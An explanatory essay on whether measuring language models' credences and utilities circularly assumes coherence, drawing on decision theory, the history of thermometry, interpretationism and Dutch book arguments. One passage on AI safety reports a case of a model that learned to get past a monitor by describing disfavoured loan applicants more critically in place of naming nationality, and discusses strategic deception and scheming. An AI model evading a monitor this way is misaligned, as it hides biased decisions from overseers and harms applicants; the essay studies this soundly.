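# Circularity in measuring what language models believe and want

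## Credence, utility and coherence, and how they are read from a language model's answers

Large language models are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. People who study them often use words that come from the study of human minds: a model believes that a statement is true, or wants one outcome more than another. To make such talk precise, researchers put numbers on it. They ask a model how probable an event is, offer it bets, make it choose between pairs of outcomes, or read the probabilities that it assigns to its next word. The general name for a procedure that gets such a number out of an agent's answers or choices is elicitation. (An agent, here, is whatever has the beliefs and makes the choices.)

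All these procedures rely on the assumption that the model is to some extent coherent, meaning that its beliefs, preferences and actions are consistent with one another. Some researchers then present the resulting numbers as evidence that the model is a coherent agent, and critics object that this argument is circular. Judging that objection requires a little decision theory, the study of how beliefs, desires and choices are related, and some idea of how a language model arrives at an answer.

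### Credence and utility

Suppose you are hungry and find a mushroom. It may be a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is deadly. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this case to introduce two quantities. Your credence in a proposition is your degree of belief in it, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The utility of an outcome is a number for how much you value it. If you are fairly confident that the mushroom is safe, the decision might look like this:

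| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied: +1 | dead: −100 |
| Don't eat | hungry: −1 | hungry: −1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence:

Eat: 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

Don't eat: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

The central rule of decision theory is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility, which here means leaving the mushroom alone, even though eating it would probably turn out well.

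The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If death had a utility of −5 instead of −100, you would still rank being satisfied above being hungry and being hungry above being dead, but eating now would have an expected utility of −0.2 and be better than going hungry. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the same preferences can be expressed on different scales, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that one therefore cannot compare utilities between agents without further assumptions. Two people may have identical utilities for three holidays on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one is thrilled by the best holiday and the other merely tolerates it. Comparing utilities between two language models has the same problem.

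An agent may also have no exact credence. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the example of a cook who is at least 0.6 and at most 0.9 confident that a stew will turn out splendidly, and has no more definite opinion. The cook can still give a single number if an experimenter insists on one.

### Three kinds of coherence

Coherence is consistency among an agent's attitudes. It involves three separate requirements, and a model can meet one while failing another.

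Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. A proposition that must be true gets credence 1, no proposition gets less than 0, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.6 that it is raining and credence 0.6 that it is not raining breaks these rules, since the two numbers should add up to 1. Schwarz's textbook gives a less obvious example, in which someone has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and only 0.5 in "A or B", although A and B cannot both be true.

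Language models break the axioms. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy even basic ones. How far the credences are from coherence also matters. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the probabilities it measured, which is unsurprising in systems not explicitly trained for it, but modest adjustments were generally enough to reach the nearest coherent set. Bayes' theorem sets a related standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models came closer to meeting it.

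Preferences are coherent when they form one ranking. That takes two properties. They must be complete: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. And they must be transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The philosopher John Broome invented a traveller, Maurice, who fails the second test. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because mountains frighten him. He would choose staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains he would choose the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. If he would also pay a little for each swap to an option he prefers, someone could lead him round the circle and collect a fee on every lap, an arrangement that philosophers call a money pump. (One can defend Maurice by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different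 outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Whether a cycle counts as a breach depends partly on how finely one describes the options.)

Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two options. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, a person may violate it, for example by being unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. But experimenters observe choices, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if preference just means what an agent picks when it has to pick, completeness holds automatically. An experimenter who accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer has therefore made the model's preferences complete by the design of the question.

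Finally, a model's actions can be inconsistent with its stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns an event a 60% probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. At those odds a £1 stake wins £2, so the expected gain by the model's own probability is 0.6 × £2 − 0.4 × £1 = £0.80, and it is positive at any credence above one third. This mismatch can occur even if the model's probabilities obey every axiom and its choices form a perfect ranking. But calling the refusal inconsistent assumes that the model wants money, since an agent with no use for money could consistently turn the bet down.

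### What the representation theorems prove

Representation theorems connect observable choices to credences and utilities, which can't be observed directly. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then options can be scored using utilities, or utilities together with credences, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher score.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about utility in 1944. The method behind it uses lotteries with known chances. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then find the lottery between those two that you consider exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

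That last step takes for granted that you value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when this is legitimate. If your preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions, then there is a utility function by which you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. One of the conditions, continuity, requires that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. The other, independence, requires that your preference between two lotteries not depend on whatever they have in common. (There is also a technical assumption that lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries reduce to simple ones.)

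In most decisions, the chances of the possible outcomes are not known. In 1954, Leonard Savage modeled such decisions as choices among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as going for a walk without an umbrella, which ends badly if it rains. Preferences among these acts can reveal beliefs. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads more likely. Savage proved that if your preferences satisfy his axioms, then there is a single probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, that together reproduce your ranking of acts by expected utility. This uniqueness depends on further assumptions about how you value outcomes.

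These theorems apply only to agents that satisfy their axioms. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Savage showed that any actual agent does, and people regularly do not. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. An experimenter who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to check first that the agent satisfies the axioms, and even then has shown only that the agent chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would.

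### How a language model produces an answer

With a language model, the "choices" are pieces of text. A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context, meaning all the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with four possible tokens after the words "So long and thanks for":

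| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again for the next one. As the temperature falls towards zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%.

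The same model can give different answers to the same question, so experimenters often ask it many times and count the answers. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3. In 100 trials, it will choose A about 70 times. At temperature 0.5 the expected count is about 84, and near temperature zero it is 100. The logits are the same in all three cases, so part of what looks like a firm preference comes from the temperature the experimenter chose.

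Context affects a model's answers as much as temperature does. A model generates each token based on everything already in its context window, including its own earlier answers, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. If an experimenter asks two questions in one conversation, the second answer may agree with the first only because the first is in the context. The experimenter can avoid this by asking each question in a fresh context window, an option psychologists lack because human subjects can't forget earlier questions on demand.

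Fresh contexts make it unclear whether the experiment measures a belief of the model in general or only of one instance, meaning the model plus the particular text in its context window. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case for a while, then branched the conversation into separate continuations and elicited a belief from each. The beliefs changed meaningfully over the course of the reasoning, so at least sometimes the belief is better attributed to the instance.

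A language model's logits come from its training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The other three stages make up post-training, in which the model learns from worked examples to follow instructions, then to produce the kind of response that people or other models have preferred, and then to reason through problems with checkable answers. After pretraining alone, a token's probability is a forecast of text. A model may give "he" a high probability after "The professor said that" because the sentence tended to continue that way in its training data, and it is not obvious that this amounts to a belief about professors. Post-training shifts the probabilities towards what the trainers rewarded. That may bring them closer to something like the model's own view, or may just teach the model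 which answers trainers favour.

### Four sources of data

The simplest way to read a credence from a language model is to ask for a probability. For example, the experimenter asks how likely it is that a patient has kidney disease, and the model writes "0.3". Smolin and Wilder ask this question in their experiments, along with variants that ask for a point on a rating scale or a range from a list. The model's number is sampled like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to agree with the model's other answers.

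Instead of asking an agent for its credence directly, one can infer it from the most the agent will pay for a bet. For an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow, a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected payoff of £0.70. So if £0.70 is the most an agent will pay for the bet, one may infer a credence of 0.7. The inference works only if the agent values the bet at its expected payoff.

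Experimenters usually estimate utilities from forced choices. They describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and require the model to reply with one letter. They repeat this many times for many pairs, then fit a utility for each outcome to the choice frequencies. Swapping the labels and asking again helps catch answers that depend only on position.

An experimenter who has access to a model's logits can compute the probabilities of the possible answers directly, without sampling. To find out how a model classifies the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If these were 0.3 and 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens, an experimenter might discard the other tokens, rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1, and report 0.75 for "positive". Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but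 with a closed model it depends on what the company exposes.

### Why AI safety needs such measurements

Several of the dangers that safety researchers test for are defined in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome, so a model that is merely wrong does not qualify. They discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised its summaries for explicitly mentioning nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to conceal something or a reflex without awareness. Smith and colleagues would guess it is a reflex, because the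 training was so narrow, but they think telling the two apart would take further investigation. They also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its answer in another conversation may be honest.

The same difficulty affects research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) take a claim of scheming to mean that a system has goals that differ from human ones, pursues them without instruction, and hides them because it knows they differ. They warn against repeating the mistakes of the 1970s research that tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Nim produced a string of sixteen signs, nearly all of them demands for an orange, and his trainer Herb Terrace came to suspect that the apes had learned only that frantic signing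 brings treats. Summerfield and colleagues want scheming researchers to rule out similarly mundane explanations before attributing goals to a system.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) states that evaluators can check whether an output is false by comparing it with the facts, but that identifying strategic deception requires detecting that the system is directed at a goal. An evaluator needs some estimate of the model's credence in a false statement before calling it a lie, and some estimate of what the model wants before calling the lie part of a scheme.

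## The charge of circularity and the replies to it

Critics argue that estimates of a model's beliefs and desires cannot be evidence of coherence if making them already relies on coherence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To turn a model's behaviour into a credence or a utility, the experimenter has to assume that the model is coherent.
2. If the model is not coherent, the number measures nothing.
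3. The method gives orderly numbers whether or not the model is coherent.
4. So the orderly numbers are no evidence that the model is coherent.

The conclusion depends only on the third premise. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose you give a model a 50% chance of being coherent, and a coherent model would certainly produce orderly numbers. If an incoherent model would certainly produce them too, seeing them should leave your estimate at 50%. If an incoherent model would produce them only one time in five, your estimate should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. The first two premises support a separate complaint, that the numbers may not be credences or utilities.

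### How well the premises hold up

Whether an experimenter has to assume coherence depends on the method. If an agent will pay at most 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, an experimenter who infers a credence of 0.7 assumes that the agent values tickets at their expected payoff. An experimenter who fits utilities to forced choices assumes that the choices come from a single ranking, plus some particular kind of noise. When a model writes "0.3", the experimenter gets a number without assuming coherence, but still assumes that the number reflects something about the model's state. That assumption could be false even if all the model's numbers were perfectly coherent.

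The second premise is too strong. Imagine a forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Her numbers may be useless for deciding whether she should carry an umbrella, since you could take her credence in rain to be 0.6 or, subtracting her other number from 1, 0.4. But if she says 0.95 and 0.2 tomorrow, you can still tell that she has become more confident of rain. So incoherent numbers can measure something roughly, and how much the incoherence matters depends on its size and on what you want the numbers for. A failed check is also ambiguous. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when reported credences break the axioms, either the underlying beliefs break them or the estimation procedure distorts those beliefs.

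That leaves the third premise, which is true of some methods and false of others. To tell which are which, one can check, for each coherence assumption a method makes, whether any data could have contradicted it.

An assumption is *built in* if no data could contradict it. In the Jackie Chan example, the experimenter divided the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by their total to get credences of 0.75 and 0.25. This rescaling makes the two credences add up to 1, as the axioms require, even for a network with random weights.

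An assumption is merely *assumed* if data could contradict it but the available data don't test it. In the example of the 70p ticket, the agent might dislike gambling and really be 0.8 confident of rain, but one price can't reveal this. If the agent would also pay only 10p for a ticket on no rain, the two prices would add up to 80p, and the experimenter would know that something was wrong.

An assumption is *tested* if the data could have contradicted it. When a researcher asks a model in separate conversations for the probability of rain and the probability of no rain, nothing forces the answers to add up to 1. If both answers are 0.6, the model has failed the test. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability function if and only if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities loses the agent money whatever happens.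 For example, someone who pays 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, spends £1.20 and gets back £1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents and notes that the check uses only the stated probabilities, so no one has to know which events occur.

One method can contain assumptions of all three kinds. Maurice, in the earlier example, prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. If you fit one score to each option, all three get the same score, since each wins one comparison and loses one, and Maurice appears to be indifferent among them. The critics are right that the scores always form a ranking, because numbers cannot form a cycle. But equal scores predict that Maurice will pick each side of a pair about half the time, and he makes the same choice every time, so an experimenter can detect the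 problem by comparing the predictions with his choices. Whether fitted utilities are evidence of coherent preferences therefore depends on how well they fit the choices.

A test is also weaker if both rain questions come in one conversation, because the model can read its first answer and subtract it from 1. Asking in separate conversations is more demanding. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* argues that even across conversations, an agent's credence that it will rain and be cold should not exceed its credence that it will rain. This treats all conversations with a model as conversations with the same agent. The checks in *Revealed Rationality* likewise apply to assessments attributed to a single agent. But Smolin and Wilder found that instances of one model can come to hold different beliefs, so two answers from separate conversations might be inconsistent without either instance being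 incoherent.

Data can also count against the assumption that actions fit stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask whether any nearly rational agent could hold the probabilities that a model states and still act as the model does. Say a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of kidney disease and recommends testing half of them. If the half it picks turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that its stated 30% leaves out, and no choice of utilities can explain that away. (A model that passes may still be misreporting its beliefs.)

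### The thermometer

Defenders of these methods can reply that all measurement depends on theory. To make a mercury thermometer, for example, you mark 0 where the mercury stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then divide the space between into a hundred equal parts. The mark at 50 is right only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check that, you would have to compare the mercury's volume with the temperature at many points, which seems to require already having a thermometer.

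Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). ("Nomic" means relating to laws.) NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes give its general form. We want to measure a quantity X that we cannot observe, so we infer it from an observable quantity Y. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), and we cannot discover f by experiment, because that would require knowing X as well as Y. In Chang's case, X is temperature. The complaint about circularity follows the same steps, with credence as X and the price of a ticket as Y.

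The choice of fluid affected the reading. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one marked in the same way reads 44 and a water one 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which fluid was right by mixing known amounts of hot and ice-cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should reach. On his scale, where water boils at 80, an equal mixture should come to 40. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury looked best. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, so De Luc had replaced an unchecked assumption about mercury with one about water. John Dalton rejected the assumption about water in 1808 and thought that such mixtures were of little use until someone had settled the question.

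In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, then at the very least all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
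| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Both mercury instruments cannot be right at 350, and Regnault could see this without knowing the true temperature. Thermometers filled with air did much better. Even with air at different densities, they stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340. (He tried another gas as well, and at around 320 its readings were nearly 3 degrees away from those of air.)

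Regnault still had to assume what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experience can prove this, but it is a far weaker assumption than a law of expansion, and thermometers could still fail a test based on it. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault showed the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals, not that it was ultimately correct. He was also lucky to get a clear result, since two types of thermometer might each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed.

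He did not start from secure foundations either. His air apparatus included mercury thermometers, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that errors there hardly mattered. Chang compares this kind of progress to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them, an example from NYU's notes on his later chapters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang and Bas van Fraassen both accept that measuring a quantity and theorizing about it depend on each other, but argue that the circle is not vicious, because scientists use each to correct the other.

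Comparing mercury thermometers corresponds, for credences, to varying one kind of elicitation in ways that should make no difference. An agent that will pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if an event happens should pay up to 70p however the question is worded. One could then compare a stated probability, a betting price and a decision with stated losses, all about the same event. If they all point to about 0.7, it becomes harder to attribute the number to a quirk of one method. Under a related rule in the encyclopedia, an instrument that presupposes the law being tested should be calibrated against another that works on a different principle. A test of whether a model maximises expected utility should therefore take at least some of the credences from a method that does not assume that it does.

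The comparison has weak points. Regnault could put two thermometers in one bath, but two questions to a language model either share a context, where the first may affect the answer to the second, or go to separate instances, which may not count as the same agent. Agreement between the answers may also be trivial, since a model that has learned the textbook formula could state 0.7, multiply by £1 and offer 70p, and the price would then add no evidence beyond the statement. And the principle of single value is less secure for credences than for temperatures. Konek's cook, whose confidence in the stew is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, might say 0.7 and bet as if it were 0.8 because the cook has no exact credence.

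Psychologists have had nearly the same argument about their own measurements. Joel Michell charged that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities and never seriously test the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that researchers who fit a statistical model treat this as a hypothesis and test it against the data. That is a good reply when the model could have fitted badly and someone checked whether it did. The appeal to thermometers has the same limit. It shows that relying on coherence need not be viciously circular, but it does not support an experimenter who used a single elicitation method and had no way to see it fail.

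### Interpretationism

Another reply comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1973 Donald Davidson described an interpreter among people whose language the interpreter doesn't know. The interpreter cannot tell what they mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean, and so must start by assuming that they are mostly right and consistent. A year later David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked what would then settle Karl's beliefs and desires. Part of his answer was that we should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour reasonable.

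Interpretationism grew out of such work. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, in Davidson's and Daniel Dennett's versions, to have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in a way that one can suitably interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the idea to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

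If interpretationists are right, the first premise of the circularity argument is true but harmless, because rationality is part of the concept of belief and no one could measure beliefs without assuming it. The second premise is also nearly true by definition, since on their view a system too incoherent to predict by assuming it is rational has no beliefs to measure. But to find out whether a given model has beliefs, someone still has to make predictions and check them.

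Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose three standards for explaining behavior by beliefs and desires. The explanation's predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to derive. An apple's "desire to fall" is easy to reason with, but we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it drop. A person's desire for coffee, by contrast, lets us predict that they will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict this more accurately, but nobody can do the calculation.

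Lederman and Mahowald give an example for language models. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The full explanation lies in the training data and a vast set of weights, and nobody can use it to make a quick prediction. We can predict such answers by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing a belief can be useful even when the model has made it up. If the model says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu contradict one another badly enough, the belief no longer explains them, and if that happened on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model has no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald do not say how much inconsistency is too much, and it is hard to see how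 anyone could name a precise amount.

The hypothesis must also make predictions that could turn out wrong. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single real number can encode any behaviour if there are no limits on how the number leads to answers. Each digit could stand for the answer to a different question, so calling the number a credence would explain nothing. They therefore require, for instance, that a higher credence in an event never make the model less likely to take an action that suits that event. Utilities need limits as well, since many different pairs of credences and utilities can fit the same choices. The better test is then to infer a belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others, as Smolin and Wilder do.

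Predicting a model's behaviour from supposed beliefs and desires is not enough to show that it has them if a simpler description predicts the behaviour equally well. Suppose a model picks whichever outcome comes first in 95% of forced choices. "It picks the first one" predicts those choices better than any set of utilities. Other rival explanations are harder to rule out. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. We can predict that the character will invite guests by supposing that it wants a party, or by supposing that the model is continuing the story in its prompt. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would need situations in which their predictions differ. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also treat this question as unsettled.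 They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find the model's behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

An obvious objection is that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. Lederman and Mahowald can exclude both the apple and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone who chatted with ELIZA for an hour might sincerely think that it had beliefs, but they would be wrong, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. Yet Lederman and Mahowald accept that quite simple creatures may qualify. On many views, they note, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, and no one worries about superintelligence in such animals.

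Others object that interpretationists disregard what goes on inside a system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the main alternative, representationalism, as the view that having a belief partly means having an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, and can cause behaviour. On this view, a system could behave just as if it believed something and still lack the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that it is less clear whether they have stable dispositions to act.

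I do not think the charge of cheapness refutes interpretationism, but it limits what one can do with the result.

If "the model believes P" means only that assuming this belief predicts the model's answers well, then the claim is as reliable as those predictions and applies to the same range of cases. Successfully predicting a model's answers to medical questions does not show that it has a hidden plan, or that it would act on the same beliefs in a situation unlike any the experimenters tried.

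### Keeling and Street's doubt

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about what researchers are doing when they say that a model is 75% confident.

The first is about meaning. Researchers generally intend such statements literally. They attribute confidence in propositions such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which is not a claim about which token comes next, so "75% confident" is not just shorthand for a next-token probability. They also often say that they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which suggests they mean more than a useful number with no belief behind it. For many purposes it would be enough for the number to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements to which a model gives 80% are true. But researchers recognise that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated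 person.

Keeling and Street add that researchers use "credences" in the mentalist sense, to mean real states that help cause behaviour. In the behaviourist sense, common in economics, credences are constructs derived from an agent's choices. A researcher who wants to know what produces a model's answers will therefore not be satisfied by the interpretationist reply that credences summarise those answers well.

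Their second claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model can move through a simulated space and then describe it, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, can also tell true statements from false ones better than chance. This suggests that the network carries information about truth, but it does not show that the information takes the form of a belief, or that it comes in degrees.

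Keeling and Street's third and most damaging claim is that even if models have credences, the techniques for measuring them may not track the truth, so attributions of credence may be generally false. They examine three techniques.

A model's stated confidence is a sampled answer, so the number depends partly on chance. Researchers can ask for it many times and look at the spread, or they can repeat the underlying question and count the answers. If a model asked who directed a film names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, they may infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on the temperature and the sampling method. Some methods draw only from the most probable tokens, and with a strict enough cut-off the model will give the same answer nearly every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no cut-off, which leaves the probabilities as training set them. They still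 see no positive reason to equate the frequency of an answer with a credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and has to name one director, will say "Fincher" every time, so the frequency of the answer does not match the person's credence.

Reading the output probabilities directly avoids the sampling but requires a rule for turning probabilities of tokens into a credence in a proposition. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model gives these probabilities:

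| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| yes, sure, absolutely | 0.15 |
| No and its equivalents | 0.15 |
| probably | 0.12 |
| triangle, Basingstoke and everything else | 0.08 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.50. But "sure" is also an affirmative answer, so a better rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens and gives 0.65. This rule still treats irrelevant tokens such as "Basingstoke" as denials. A third rule discards those tokens and divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.65 / 0.80, or about 0.81. It also discards "probably", although that word expresses the sort of attitude the researcher wants to measure, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 50% chance of saying "Yes". The third rule also builds in part of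 coherence, because the shares for yes and no must add up to 1.

The probabilities can also change when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" The two wordings are then like two instruments of the same type that disagree about the same thing, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did when they were made from different kinds of glass.

Keeling and Street call it a distinct possibility that the attributions are generally false, but they do not argue that they are. Much of their case is that no one has explained why a model's answers should reliably reflect its credences. Regnault had no such explanation for air thermometers either, but he made progress by comparing their readings. Many answers together could also be a good guide to a credence even if each answer alone is unreliable.

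Smolin and Wilder's experiments come closest to an answer along these lines. They sampled at temperature 1 and treated each response as a noisy sign of one underlying belief. In the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted held-out responses, and a single stated probability predicted them over 90% as well as the belief inferred from all the other responses. This is good evidence that stated probabilities track something that also predicts decisions, at least in the three kinds of problem they studied. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. To show that credences in the mentalist sense exist, researchers would have to find an internal state that varies with the stated probability, change it, and see whether the model's reports and decisions both change as they would if its belief had changed.

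## Betting prices as a measure of credence

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that the established way to measure someone's belief was to propose a bet and see what odds they would accept. He thought the method was basically sound but inexact, and de Finetti built a theory of probability on the same idea in the 1930s. Under the betting interpretation, as philosophers now call it, your credence in E is your fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if E is true and nothing if it is false. A price is fair if you would buy the ticket at that price or lower and sell it at that price or higher.

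*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring credence by betting prices to weighing. A chunk of iron has a mass of 2 kg if it balances two copies of a standard kilogram, and an agent has a credence of 0.7 if it is indifferent between buying and selling, for 70p, a bet that pays £1. If this is a definition, having the credence is nothing more than being ready to trade at that price. A more modest view is that the credence is something else and the price is a sign of it. People who experiment on language models usually need only the modest view.

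### Dutch books and how to find them

Take again the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, who buys both tickets:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 60p | −60p | +40p |
| Total | −20p | −20p |

A set of bets like this, with a loss in every column, is a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would instead buy the tickets from the agent, paying 80p for a guaranteed £1. The agent also loses in the earlier example, where its credences are 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". It buys tickets on A and B for 60p in total and sells a ticket on "A or B" for 50p. It then owes the buyer whatever it wins on its own tickets, so it loses 10p.

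The half of de Finetti's theorem that rules out a Dutch book against coherent credences is easy to prove. If an agent's credences obey the probability axioms and it trades only at prices it considers fair or better, it expects no loss on any single bet. Expected payoffs add up, so it also expects no loss on all the bets together. It would expect a loss if the bets together lost money in every possible case, so they cannot form a Dutch book.

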